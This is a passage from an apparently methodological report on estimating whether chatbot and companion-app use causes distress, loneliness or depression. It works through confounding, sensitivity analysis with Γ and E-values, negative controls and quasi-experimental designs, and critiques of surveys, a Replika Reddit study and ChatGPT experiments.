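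These simulations used strong associations, with odds ratios of 1.5 or 6, so many real omissions would do less damage. An omission can also be harmless. *Comparing g-computation, propensity score-based weighting, and targeted maximum likelihood estimation* (Ren, Cislo and colleagues, 2023) simulated trials whose comparison patients came from outside the trial. It tested five methods, including G-computation but not full matching, on 3,000 samples of 200 people. In one scenario, the missing characteristic influenced treatment only through a recorded one. The five adjusted estimates for a continuous outcome were between 3.90 and 4.06, against a true effect of 4.04 and an unadjusted estimate of 2.95.

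In another scenario, the missing characteristic also influenced treatment directly. Adjustment then removed only 57% to 70% of the bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 51% to 81% of the time. The direct link was not especially strong, since an increase of one standard deviation in the missing characteristic multiplied the odds of treatment by 1.34 among people with the same value of the recorded characteristic.

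For a chatbot study, this means that an unrecorded bereavement would not bias the estimate if it led people to the app only by making them lonely, and the researchers adjusted for loneliness measured before anyone started using the app. If some bereaved people downloaded the app for another reason, such as not sleeping, adjusting for loneliness would remove only part of the bias. The analyst can't tell from the data which of these is true. The estimate may still be biased even if it stays the same as she adds more recorded characteristics. Loh and Vansteelandt use this kind of stability to choose what to adjust for, but they first assume that the full set of recorded characteristics is sufficient to remove confounding.

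### Who holds the missing records

A study of AI harm would need at least four kinds of information about people from before they started using the AI system, and no single organisation is likely to have all of it.

| Characteristic | Who holds it | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier diagnoses and treatment | Health services | People who never sought care |
| Recent life events, such as a bereavement or job loss | Users and non-users themselves | Events they forget or would rather not report |
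| Isolation | Users and non-users themselves | Changes between one survey and the next |
| Reasons for starting | Users, and sometimes platforms, through sign-up questions or first messages | Anything equivalent for non-users |

Platforms have the best records of use, but they know little or nothing about people who never signed up. Health services have records on both users and non-users but seldom know who uses a chatbot. Researchers would have to link the two sources, usually with people's consent, and those who consent may differ from those who refuse.

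Reasons for starting to use an AI system are especially hard to compare between users and non-users, because non-users have none. A survey could instead ask everyone in advance whether they often want someone to talk to at night. Asking afterwards is riskier, because people who have become seriously distressed may remember the earlier months differently from people who have stayed well.

Recording a characteristic inaccurately can be almost as damaging as not recording it. Suppose the researchers in the running example used a short questionnaire that correctly classified 80% of highly distressed adults and 90% of the others.

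| Questionnaire result | Users | Non-users | Non-users' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low distress | 920 | 6,680 | 6.0% |
| High distress | 880 | 1,520 | 23.4% |

The non-users who score high include 720 people with low distress, which lowers the group's risk from 40% to 23.4%. Weighting the risks of high-scoring and low-scoring non-users by the share of users with each score puts the users' risk without the chatbot at 14.5%, but the true figure is 24.4%. Full matching and G-computation would therefore both estimate the effect on users as 15.9 points instead of 6.0. Although the questionnaire classifies 88% of people correctly, adjusting for it removes only about a third of the bias.

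A questionnaire can also measure the wrong period. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) measured depression with the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about the previous two weeks. If the PHQ-9 were the only baseline measure, researchers could not distinguish a person between episodes of recurrent depression from a person who had never been depressed, even though the person with recurrent depression is probably at much higher risk of depression over the next three months.

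### How much hidden bias a matched comparison can withstand

When an analyst can't record a characteristic, she can at least work out how strong it would have to be to change her conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. For matched sets, the standard version is due to Rosenbaum. It uses a number, Γ (gamma), that limits how much two people in the same set can differ in their odds of using the chatbot. If their probabilities of use are πᵢ and πⱼ, then:

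1/Γ ≤ [πᵢ / (1 − πᵢ)] / [πⱼ / (1 − πⱼ)] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, people in the same set are equally likely to be users, as in a randomised trial. If Γ is 2, an unrecorded characteristic could double one person's odds of use compared with those of another person in the same set.

Suppose that, among the 1,000 pairs of highly distressed adults in the running example, only the user became seriously distressed in 300 pairs and only the non-user did in 200. If the chatbot affected nobody, the same person in each of these 500 pairs would have become distressed whichever of the two used it. The chance that this person was the user is 50% if Γ is 1, and at most Γ/(1 + Γ) otherwise.

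| Γ | Highest chance that the distressed person is the user | Expected number of such pairs | Highest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 250 | Below 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 273 | 0.008 |
| 1.3 | 56.5% | 283 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 300 | 0.52 |

In a one-sided test, the result is no longer significant at the 5% level once Γ reaches about 1.29. At 1.5, hidden bias alone could produce the 300 pairs observed. More data would move this threshold closer to 1.5 but never past it. The arithmetic is harder in sets with several users or non-users, but the limit on the odds means the same thing.

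A Γ of 1.29 is a low threshold, because the survey by Ueda and colleagues found that people in counselling had about twice the odds of using AI for support. However, the p-values in the table assume the worst case, in which the unrecorded characteristic predicts serious distress almost perfectly. A characteristic that predicted distress less well would need a stronger link with AI use to raise the p-values as much. Γ describes a hypothetical amount of bias and does not estimate how much the study has.

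### The E-value

An analyst can apply a different calculation to any risk ratio, whichever method produced it. It takes account of both of the confounder's associations, and comes from a bound that Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved. Let RR_EU be the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common among users than non-users, and RR_UD the largest ratio by which the confounder changes the risk of the outcome. Confounding can then inflate the observed risk ratio by at most:

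B = (RR_EU × RR_UD) / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

The bound holds whether the confounder is one characteristic or many. In the running example, high distress is 4.56 times as common among users as among non-users, and it raises the risk by a factor of up to 8.33. B is then 3.19. Dividing the crude risk ratio of 3.28 by 3.19 gives 1.03, so an analyst who knew these two associations could conclude that the chatbot raises users' risk by at least 3%. The true ratio is 1.25, so the bound is correct but cautious. It assumes the most confounding that those associations could produce.

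Usually nobody knows either association. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, therefore proposed reporting the E-value, the smallest strength that both associations would need, if they were equal, to explain away the whole observed ratio. Setting both to E and B to the observed risk ratio RR gives:

E² / (2E − 1) = RR

E² − 2 × RR × E + RR = 0

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

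If one association is weaker than E, the other has to be stronger. An analyst should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. In one of VanderWeele and Ding's examples, formula-fed babies were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed babies. The E-value is 7.2 for the estimate and 3.0 for the confidence limit, so a confounder such as smoking would have to be very strong to account for the difference in deaths.

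The figures for AI use are much lower. Perlis and colleagues found that people who used AI daily had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46), after adjusting for age, income, education and other demographic characteristics. The formula uses a risk ratio, which an odds ratio exaggerates when the outcome is as common as this one (26.5% of the sample). When more than 15% of people have the outcome, VanderWeele and Ding recommend using the square root of the odds ratio instead.

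Approximate risk ratio = √1.29 = 1.14

E-value = 1.14 + √(1.14 × 0.14) = 1.53

The lower confidence limit gives an E-value of 1.35. This calculation uses the square root of the odds ratio, which only roughly approximates the risk ratio. Among people who used AI less than daily, 25.9% had at least moderate depression. With that as the baseline risk, the odds ratio converts to a risk ratio of about 1.20, and the E-values become about 1.69 for the estimate and 1.45 for the lower confidence limit.

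Earlier depression, which the analysis didn't adjust for, could plausibly explain an association of this size. It strongly predicts later depression, so its link with the outcome is probably well above 1.7, and its link with AI use could then be weaker than the E-value and still explain the association. Suppose that 20% of less frequent users had a history of depression and that such a history quadrupled the risk. If 27% of daily users had one, that difference alone would produce a ratio of 1.14, and 31% would produce 1.20.

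We do not know whether daily users differ that much. The stronger association in Ueda and colleagues' study was with using AI for mental health support, a much narrower activity than daily use. The E-value also covers only confounding, not reverse causation.

### Objections to E-values

The E-value depends only on the size of the risk ratio, so analysts can't use it to tell a good study from a bad one. In the running example, ranking the two estimates by E-value would lead an analyst to trust the wrong one. The crude ratio of 3.28 has an E-value of 6.0, although most of it is due to confounding, while the correct ratio of 1.25 has an E-value of only 1.8.

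Sjölander and Greenland argue in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* that E-values can mislead in both directions. A high E-value may give false reassurance, because dozens of weak unrecorded confounders can have a strong combined effect. But adjusting for recorded characteristics such as age and sex often removes much of the bias from unrecorded ones, so a low E-value may cause needless alarm.

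They tested this on records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, asking whether anti-inflammatory drugs were associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. They treated the 14 recorded characteristics as the only confounders, so they could leave some out and compare the result with a known answer. Adjusting for none of them gave a risk ratio of 1.24 instead of 1.15, a bias of 7%, and an E-value of 1.79. The omitted characteristics' true associations were far larger than the E-value, at 9.93 with drug use and 261 with the outcome. Both are maximums over every combination of the 14 characteristics, so a few unusual combinations can make them very large even when most patients contribute little bias. Putting those values into the bound gives a lowest possible risk ratio of 0.13, which is too low to be useful.

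Researchers also tend to interpret their own E-values generously. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that reported E-values, and only 14 of them concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions. *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver* treats an E-value of 1.25 as the usual minimum for a causal relationship, although VanderWeele and Ding propose no threshold. The association between daily AI use and depression would meet that minimum.

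*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) recommends naming the confounders most likely to be missing and comparing the E-value with associations measured in other studies. It also says that if three or four important confounders are known to be missing, the data probably can't support a reasonable estimate. A chatbot study that did not record users' diagnoses, life events, isolation or reasons for starting to use the chatbot would have this problem.

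The E-value may be most useful before a study begins. Researchers who expect a risk ratio of about 1.25 can calculate that a confounder could explain it away if it were associated with both the exposure and the outcome by risk ratios of 1.8 each. They can then decide whether to collect better records or run a randomised trial.

### Negative-control outcomes

A negative-control outcome is an outcome that the chatbot can't affect but that has the same unrecorded causes as the outcome of interest. An analyst repeats the whole analysis with this outcome and should find no effect. If she finds one, the groups still differ in some way she hasn't adjusted for.

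In a three-month study, new arthritis diagnoses might serve as a check for unrecorded differences in health. A companion app can't give anyone arthritis in that time, but people in poor health may be more isolated and more likely to download such an app. If users had more new diagnoses than matched non-users, poorer health among users would be a likely reason, and it could also be inflating the estimate of the app's effect on distress.

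The check assumes that the chatbot doesn't affect the control outcome, which can be hard to guarantee. For example, a chatbot that told users with sore joints to see a doctor would raise the number of arthritis diagnoses. The check also detects only causes that the two outcomes share, so finding no association with arthritis would offer little reassurance about bereavement. A negative control can reveal bias, but it doesn't estimate the chatbot's effect on any user. The analyst could subtract the bias only by assuming that it is equally large for both outcomes.

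### Designs that need fewer recorded characteristics

Some designs replace the assumption that the records are complete with a different one. They also estimate effects on different people.

| Design | Main assumption | Whose effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison with a control group | Without the chatbot, users' average outcome would have changed as much as non-users' | People who started using it |
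| Outage | The outage's timing is unrelated to distress, and it matters only through lost access | People who would have used the chatbot during the outage |
| Age restriction | Nothing else relevant changes at the age limit | People near the limit who use the chatbot only if it is allowed |
| Model withdrawal | Without the withdrawal, its users would have changed as much as users of a comparable model | People using the model when it was withdrawn |

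A **before-and-after comparison** subtracts the change in non-users' scores from the change in users' scores. Suppose users' average distress score rose from 12 to 15 over three months, while non-users' rose from 7 to 8. The estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 points. Any characteristic that kept users' scores higher by a constant amount cancels out, even if nobody recorded it.

The design does not remove differences that change over time. A widow who downloads an app in her worst week will probably feel somewhat better three months later whatever she does, so the app will appear to have helped. If someone's distress was already rising, the app would appear harmful. Comparing the two groups' scores over several earlier months can reveal such trends, but not a crisis that began the week before the download.

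The before-and-after comparison also depends on the choice of outcome. The running example follows only adults who aren't yet seriously distressed, so the risk before use is zero in both groups. The comparison would therefore subtract a baseline difference of zero and return the crude difference of 21.2 points. Even with scores, equal changes in points are unequal in percentages when the groups start at different levels, so the analyst has to justify the choice of scale.

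**Outages.** If a chatbot's servers fail for a day, researchers can compare its users' distress that day with their distress on similar days, and with the distress of people who use another service. Loss of access is unrelated to users' distress, unless the servers failed because a disaster sent many people to the chatbot at once. The comparison estimates how a brief interruption affects people who already depend on the service to some degree, including the effects of irritation and of switching to a rival. It can't show how three months of use affects a new user.

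**Age restrictions.** People just above and just below a minimum age should be very similar, so a jump in outcomes at that age can reveal an effect. Suppose that 30% of people just above the limit use the chatbot, compared with 10% just below it, and that 9% and 8% become seriously distressed. The limit changes the behaviour of only 20% of people. If it affects distress only through use, they must account for the whole 1-point difference:

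Effect on people whose use the limit changes = (9% − 8%) / (30% − 10%) = 5 points

The calculation also assumes that forbidding the chatbot doesn't prompt anyone to use it. A limit of 18 would be a poor choice for such a study in many countries, because people can also first buy alcohol or leave home at that age. If teenagers lie about their birthdays, researchers need true ages from another source.

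When a company retires a model, everyone loses access to it, including people who would never have chosen to stop using it. Researchers can compare how its users' outcomes change from before to after the withdrawal with the change over the same period among users of a model that stayed available. They should begin the "after" period when the company announces the withdrawal, since some users will leave or become upset before it happens.

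This design comes closest to a regulator's decision to withdraw a product, because the regulator also needs to know about any distress at losing it. The same distress makes it harder to tell whether the model harmed the people who took it up, because it can hide a benefit of no longer using the model. A company that has to retire a model anyway could cut off a random half of accounts a month early, and the comparison would then need no assumption about trends.

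## What studies of chatbot users have found

Most studies of chatbot users are surveys that measure use and distress at the same time. They generally find more distress among users, but the size of the gap depends on what kind of use the researchers asked about.

### Surveys

In spring 2025, Perlis and colleagues asked 20,847 US adults how often they used AI. After adjustment for demographic characteristics, people who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point depression scale than people who never used it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62). That difference is about 0.16 standard deviations. It was no larger for people who used AI several times a day, who scored 0.86 points higher.

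As the E-value calculation showed, a moderately strong confounder such as earlier depression could explain the whole association. Perlis and colleagues tested one alternative explanation, that heavy AI users spend more time online, by adding social media use to the model. The association did not change.

Personal use was associated with a depression score 0.31 points higher, while use for work or school had no significant association with depression. Many people use AI at work because their job requires it, so work use is probably the type of use in the survey that depended least on how people felt. We would expect it to show no clear association if distressed people seek out chatbots for comfort, but also if personal conversations do harm and using AI for work does not.

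The survey also illustrates how little the choice of estimand can matter compared with confounding. The association was 1.22 points among people aged 25 to 44 and 1.38 among those aged 45 to 64, with no clear association in younger or older adults. Suppose these were the effects of daily use, and the effect on everyone else were zero. Averaging them over each group's ages, as G-computation would, gives:

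Effect on daily users = 0.539 × 1.22 + 0.290 × 1.38 = 1.06 points

Effect on the whole sample = 0.391 × 1.22 + 0.319 × 1.38 = 0.92 points

The two estimands differ by 0.14 points, whereas an unrecorded history of depression could account for the entire point.

Other surveys asked about narrower kinds of use. University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults, using data from 2023 and 2024. Of those who asked AI health questions, about 52% screened positive for anxiety and 47% for depression, compared with 43% and 38% of those who didn't. Their adjusted odds were 52% higher for anxiety and 46% higher for depression. Because both conditions were common in the sample, these increases in odds overstate the increases in risk. The risk of anxiety was only 21% higher (52% versus 43%).

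The published percentages give crude odds ratios of about 1.44 for anxiety and 1.45 for depression, so adjusting for age, race, sex and socioeconomic status hardly changed the result. This is only weak evidence against confounding, because an estimate can stay stable even when the adjustment omits an important confounder.

Anxiety is also an obvious reason to ask health questions. Yusen Zhai, who led the Florida study, suggests there may be a loop in which a worried person asks for reassurance, gets an answer, thinks of a new doubt and asks again. If so, anxiety is both a cause and a result of use, and a single survey can't separate the two.

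Russell and colleagues surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 for a paper in *JAMA Network Open*, summarised on a Russian medical news site (Хусаинов, 2026, *Треть молодых людей обращались к чат-ботам за психологической поддержкой*). About a third had used a chatbot for mental health support, and 27% had done so in the past month. These recent users had 2.29 times the adjusted odds of clinically significant depressive symptoms and 1.88 times the odds of anxiety symptoms, according to a Ukrainian news report (24 Канал, 2026, *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів*).

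The same users were 50% more likely to turn to friends for support and 63% more likely to turn to family. Chatbots may have encouraged this, but a simpler explanation is that people who feel bad look for help in several places at once, including chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a nationally representative survey of adolescents and young adults, is consistent with that explanation. Those who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for mental health advice (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03).

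Across the surveys, the association with distress is stronger when the use is more closely tied to distress.

| Kind of use | Survey | Adjusted odds ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI, at least daily | Perlis and colleagues | 1.29 | Depression |
| AI for health questions | University of Florida | 1.46 | Depression |
| AI for mental health concerns, at least weekly | Ueda and colleagues | 1.71 | Depression or anxiety |
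| AI for mental health support, past month | Russell and colleagues | 2.29 | Depression |

The surveys covered different ages and adjusted for different characteristics, so the order could be a coincidence. Even if it isn't, it doesn't show the direction of cause. The same order could appear because distress leads people to choose certain uses or because the product does the most harm in emotional conversations.

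An unadjusted odds ratio can't show whether chatbot use leads to distress or distress leads to use, because it is the same in both directions. In an invented sample of 1,000 adults, 60 are distressed users, 90 are distressed non-users, 200 are calm users and 650 are calm non-users. The odds of distress are 60/200 among users and 90/650 among non-users, a ratio of 2.17. The odds of use are 60/90 among distressed people and 200/650 among calm people, also a ratio of 2.17.

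### Replika users on Reddit

Following people over time can at least show whether their distress rose after they started using a chatbot. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Reddit histories of 3,451 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in a Replika forum. The study compared each user's posts in the year before and the year after their first post in such a forum.

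The three comparison groups were people who posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who posted in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals and not about AI. Each group is useful for a different question. Comparing Replika users with ChatGPT users, for example, might show what is particular to companion chatbots but would miss any harm that all chatbots cause.

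Yuan and colleagues estimated propensity scores from posting activity, the 500 most common words, measures of emotional language, and earlier signs of distress. They divided the scores into 100 equal bands, dropped people with extreme scores, and kept the 70 bands that had enough users and comparison people. They then compared the two groups within each band. They also ran a before-and-after regression.

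Software trained on forums about loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress and suicide detected signs of distress in people's language. Only the results for loneliness and suicidal thoughts were consistent across both analyses and all three comparison groups. The loneliness measure was 63% to 106% higher among Replika users than among matched comparison people, and the measure of suicidal thoughts was 28% to 52% higher. The results for depression, anxiety and stress depended on the method. In the matched analysis, for example, the anxiety measure was 20% lower among Replika users than among voice-assistant users, but the before-and-after regression showed no significant difference.

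The paper calls its matched estimate an average treatment effect, but it weights each band by its number of Replika users, so the estimate is closer to the average effect on users. Even that is approximate, because the matching kept only 1,984 of the 3,451 users. It dropped the other 43% because their scores were too unusual or they had too few counterparts. The results don't apply to these users, who may well include the people most typical of Replika's users.

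### Balance after matching

The largest standardised mean difference was 0.42 before matching and 0.23 afterwards. Yuan and colleagues used a limit of 0.25, but many analysts prefer 0.1.

With more than 500 characteristics, some imbalance will remain by chance. If the matched groups were otherwise alike, the standard error of each difference would be about 0.03, and the largest of the 500 differences would probably be around 0.1. A difference of 0.23 is therefore hard to attribute to chance.

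How much the imbalance matters depends on which characteristic is imbalanced, and the paper doesn't report that. An imbalance in how often people wrote "movie" would be harmless. In the running example, an imbalance of 0.23 in baseline distress would mean that the share of highly distressed people was about 10 percentage points higher among users than among their matches. The estimated effect on users would then be 9.4 points instead of 6.0.

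The before-and-after regression gives some protection only if the groups were changing in the same way beforehand. Yuan and colleagues checked this only by looking at graphs of earlier trends.

### The start date and the forum posts

People may first post on the forum months after they start using Replika. A woman who installed the app in January and first posted in June has five months of use in her "before" year. The analysis will treat any harm Replika did in those months as part of her starting condition.

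A distressing event may also have prompted a user's first post. In February 2023, near the start of the study period, Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, which Yuan and colleagues note caused widespread distress. For users who joined a forum to complain about the removal, the comparison would measure the effect of losing the feature rather than of using Replika.

Selecting Replika users by the phrase "my Replika" creates another problem, because they could have written it long after their start date. Someone who tried the app, disliked it and left would probably never write it. People qualified for the comparison group just by posting in a forum, so only the Replika group is restricted to people who formed some attachment.

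Yuan and colleagues may also have counted posts in the Replika forums as outcomes. They collected each person's entire Reddit history and don't mention excluding those forums. By definition, each person's first post in a Replika forum came on or after their start date. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase one post by someone who has been losing friends, feels lonely, and asks whether Replika could help. The software would presumably flag this post as expressing loneliness, although it describes how the person felt before using the app.

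A small number of such posts would be enough to affect the loneliness estimates, which are 0.44% to 0.58% in the before-and-after regression. If these are percentage points, that is about one extra flagged post in every 200.

Language is an imperfect measure of distress. The software was about 90% accurate on test data that included many posts from a loneliness forum. Perhaps 2% of ordinary Reddit posts express loneliness. At 90% accuracy, the software would flag 1.8% of ordinary posts correctly and 9.8% wrongly, so about 84% of the flagged posts would be false alarms. If false alarms were equally common before and after the start date, they would only add noise. But people who begin writing about relationships and companionship may trigger more of them without feeling any worse.

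### Loneliness that fell in the comparison groups

Yuan and colleagues report that lonely language rose by only 0.03 among Replika users, and fell by 0.43 among chatbot users, 0.47 among voice-assistant users and 0.30 among people who didn't post about AI. The fall in each comparison group accounts for more than nine-tenths of the difference between that group and Replika users, but the paper describes the result as an increase in loneliness among Replika users.

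Replika might have kept its users from sharing in a general improvement. But the matching could also produce this pattern. Suppose that half of the variation in people's lonely language in a given year is lasting and half is temporary. Replika users average 4% lonely posts, and comparison people average 2%.

| | Year before | Year after, if Replika has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replika users | 4% | 4% |
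| All comparison people | 2% | 2% |
| Matched comparison people | 4% | 3% |

To match the Replika users, the analyst has to pick comparison people who also average 4%. Many of these people were having an unusually lonely year, so the next year they move halfway back to their own group's average. The Replika users are already at their usual level and stay there. The analyst finds a gap of 1 percentage point and attributes it to the app, even though the app had no effect.

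Statisticians call this drift regression to the mean. A graph of trends before the start date might not show it, because the analyst matched on the year before that date and the drift begins only when that year ends. Regression to the mean is a less plausible explanation for the results on suicidal language, which rose by 0.12 among Replika users while falling by 0.10 to 0.19 in the comparison groups.

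### What full matching and G-computation would change

Yuan and colleagues' bands resemble a coarse form of full matching. Each band contains an average of 28 Replika users and 81 to 97 people from each comparison group, all with similar scores. Full matching would replace the bands with much smaller sets of people whose scores are even closer.

Yuan and colleagues seem to have used one propensity score model for all the comparison groups. An analyst could instead match separately for each group, since the characteristics that distinguish Replika users from film fans may not distinguish them from ChatGPT users. She could also match exactly on bands of earlier loneliness and posting activity, use the propensity score only within those bands, and limit the size of the matched sets. These changes would probably reduce the imbalance of 0.23 and could bring back some of the 1,467 missing users.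 She should still report separately on any user who had no close counterpart.

G-computation could use a model fitted to only the comparison group to predict Replika users' lonely language in the second year from everything recorded in the first. The estimated effect would be in percentage points of posts, which is easier to interpret than a 106% increase. With more than 500 predictors, the analysis would need a machine-learning model or a much shorter list of words.

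Neither method would fix the start date, remove the forum posts, or prevent regression to the mean. In the invented example, comparison people with 4% lonely posts fall to 3%, so the G-computation model would predict 3% for Replika users and estimate the same false effect of 1 point.

The analyst could test for this problem by matching people on only the first six months of the earlier year, then comparing them over the next six. Replika can't have affected anyone who truly hadn't started using it, so a gap in those months would show that the matched groups would have diverged without it. She could also drop every post in the forums that defined the groups. She would need Replika's own records to find the real start date.

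### Experiments on how people use chatbots

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The estimand is therefore the difference in outcomes between versions of a chatbot, averaged over people willing to join such a study. Most participants (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot.

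Every participant used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether using it is better than not using it. Over the four weeks, average loneliness fell slightly and people spent less time socialising. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, since there was no group of non-users for comparison.

At a given level of daily use, people assigned to either voice ended the study slightly less lonely than people assigned to text, by 0.04 points for the neutral voice and 0.03 for the expressive one, on a scale from 1 to 4. But these comparisons adjust for daily use, which the assignment itself affected. People used the chatbot for an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive voice. If a voice makes people lonelier by keeping them on the chatbot longer, adjusting for time removes that harm from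 the estimate.

The correction could be as large as the finding. Longer daily use went with more loneliness, with a coefficient of 0.03. If that coefficient is per minute, the differences without the adjustment would be roughly:

Neutral voice = −0.04 + 0.03 × 1.21 = 0.00

Expressive voice = −0.03 + 0.03 × 1.81 = +0.02

A company deciding whether to add a voice to its chatbot would want these unadjusted figures, because it can't hold constant the time users spend with the chatbot when it adds the voice.

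The finding about heavy use is observational, because the study did not assign some participants to use the chatbot for longer than others. Those who spent more time with it each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and report more loneliness in the fourth week, and adjusting for their loneliness at the start would not account for the break-up.

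This is the problem of distress and use affecting each other. The version of G-computation designed for it would need weekly records of loneliness and use, along with events such as the break-up. The random assignment changed how long people talked, but an analyst could attribute differences in loneliness between the voice and text groups to the extra minutes only if the voice had no other effect on people, which is implausible.

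Other studies of heavy use have the same weakness. Phang and colleagues (2025), working on the same project, analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. As Perlis and colleagues summarise the results, some people with prolonged daily use showed signs of dependence and withdrew socially, while briefer use was associated with better wellbeing. Platform records measure use far more accurately than surveys do, but they don't show why some people use a chatbot for hours. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, linked intensive use to lower wellbeing, particularly among people with little support offline. It included no non-users, so it could only compare different ways of using a companion.

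### Experiments on use itself

Two experiments described earlier come closer to comparing use with non-use. The 21-day trial found no overall effect of an AI companion on loneliness. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI for fourteen days instead of one lowered loneliness by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

The two results may not conflict, because the 21-day trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If it divided its 183 participants evenly, its 95% margin of error would be about 0.29 standard deviations, or 0.17 if the analysis adjusted for loneliness at the start and this had a correlation of 0.8 with loneliness at the end. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 3,100 people, or 1,100 with the same adjustment.

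One of the experiments gave people a companion that most of them had presumably not been looking for, and the other took away a general assistant that its users already relied on. Perlis and colleagues cite a randomised trial that found benefits from a chatbot trained specifically to discuss mental health symptoms. None of these trials estimates the effect of Replika on the people who choose it.

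Research on social media may indicate how the evidence on chatbots will develop. Perlis and colleagues describe surveys linking frequent social media use with depression and anxiety, and two randomised trials in which giving it up briefly had benefits that were "extremely modest in magnitude". A meta-analysis of abstention studies found no benefit. If chatbots follow the same pattern, most of the association in surveys will reflect who the heavy users are. This is a reason to expect small average effects, but it provides little evidence about severe harm to a few people.

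### Accounts without a comparison group

Individual accounts can include details that the larger studies miss. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots. One said Replika was enough and there was little need for friends. Another had used a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend, and found that it helped. A third had chosen a character that resembled a partner who had died.

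The last account shows how a bereavement can lead someone to a companion app and also affect how they feel a year later. An analysis of word counts probably wouldn't fully capture that bereavement. Interviews are therefore a good source of candidate confounders and possible mechanisms, but they can't show how common either is. Yuan and colleagues recruited people through companion forums and Facebook groups, so someone who had tried an app for a week and forgotten about it was unlikely to take part.

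Reports of severe harm are also limited, since people come forward because they were harmed. The 19 people whose chat logs Mehta and colleagues studied had all experienced delusions. The logs can show what the chatbot wrote before and after a delusion appeared, but not how many people had similar conversations and stayed well.

The number of reports does not show whether a chatbot raises the risk of psychosis. Suppose 50 million people use a chatbot, and 2 in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 people, would have a first psychotic episode in a given year whether they used it or not. If one in twenty of those 10,000 discussed their delusions with the chatbot, there would be 500 alarming chat logs even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If it raised the risk by a fifth, it would cause 2,000 more episodes, but a collection of a few hundred reports would look much the same.

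Doctors who suspect that a drug has caused a reaction check whether the reaction stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they resume. Similarly, a report of a user whose delusions faded after they lost access to a chatbot, and came back within days of regaining it, would be stronger evidence that the chatbot caused harm than a report of a user who was already ill and happened to use one. Even then, the returning delusions might have led the person back to the chatbot.

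Health records could supply the missing comparison group only if doctors knew which patients used a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* found that 63.3% of adolescents who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. A study that relied on doctors' notes would count most of these users as non-users, which would usually make any effect look smaller than it is.

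### Where the studies agree and conflict

In the surveys, the platform data and the experiment by Fang and colleagues, people who used chatbots more intensively tended to be worse off. The results are similar partly because all three share a flaw, which is that people chose how much to use the chatbot. All three might therefore be measuring the distress that leads people to heavy use, so their agreement is less convincing than it would be if their weaknesses were independent.

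The results for personal use are more consistent. Perlis and colleagues found that people who used AI for personal purposes scored 0.31 points higher on the depression scale, or about 0.05 standard deviations. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned to personal conversations ended up 0.03 points lonelier than people assigned to open-ended ones, or about 0.04 standard deviations. The outcomes and comparisons differ, so the similar sizes may be a coincidence. But distress can't have led people to choose personal conversations in the experiment, because the type of conversation was assigned.

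Contrary to what the surveys might suggest, people the experiment assigned to personal conversations became less dependent on the chatbot than people assigned to open-ended ones. Among those who used the chatbot longest each day, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence. A rule that discouraged emotional conversations could therefore reduce loneliness slightly but make some people more dependent on the chatbot.

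The sharpest conflict is between Yuan and colleagues, who found markedly more lonely language after people joined a Replika forum, and the 21-day trial, which found no overall effect of a companion on loneliness. The trial was small, and much of the Reddit result may be due to the use of forum posts and to regression to the mean. Both results could also be right, because they estimate effects on different people. A trial that recruits people who weren't looking for a companion estimates something close to the average treatment effect (ATE), while Yuan and colleagues estimate an effect on people who sought one out and may be more susceptible.

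A trial could test this by recruiting people who are about to download a companion app and asking a random half of them to wait three months. It would estimate the effect on users directly, without needing to record why they wanted the app. With about 1,000 participants, it could detect a modest change in loneliness, but it would be far too small to detect a rare harm such as psychosis. The only evidence on psychosis described here comes from people who were already ill when researchers found them.
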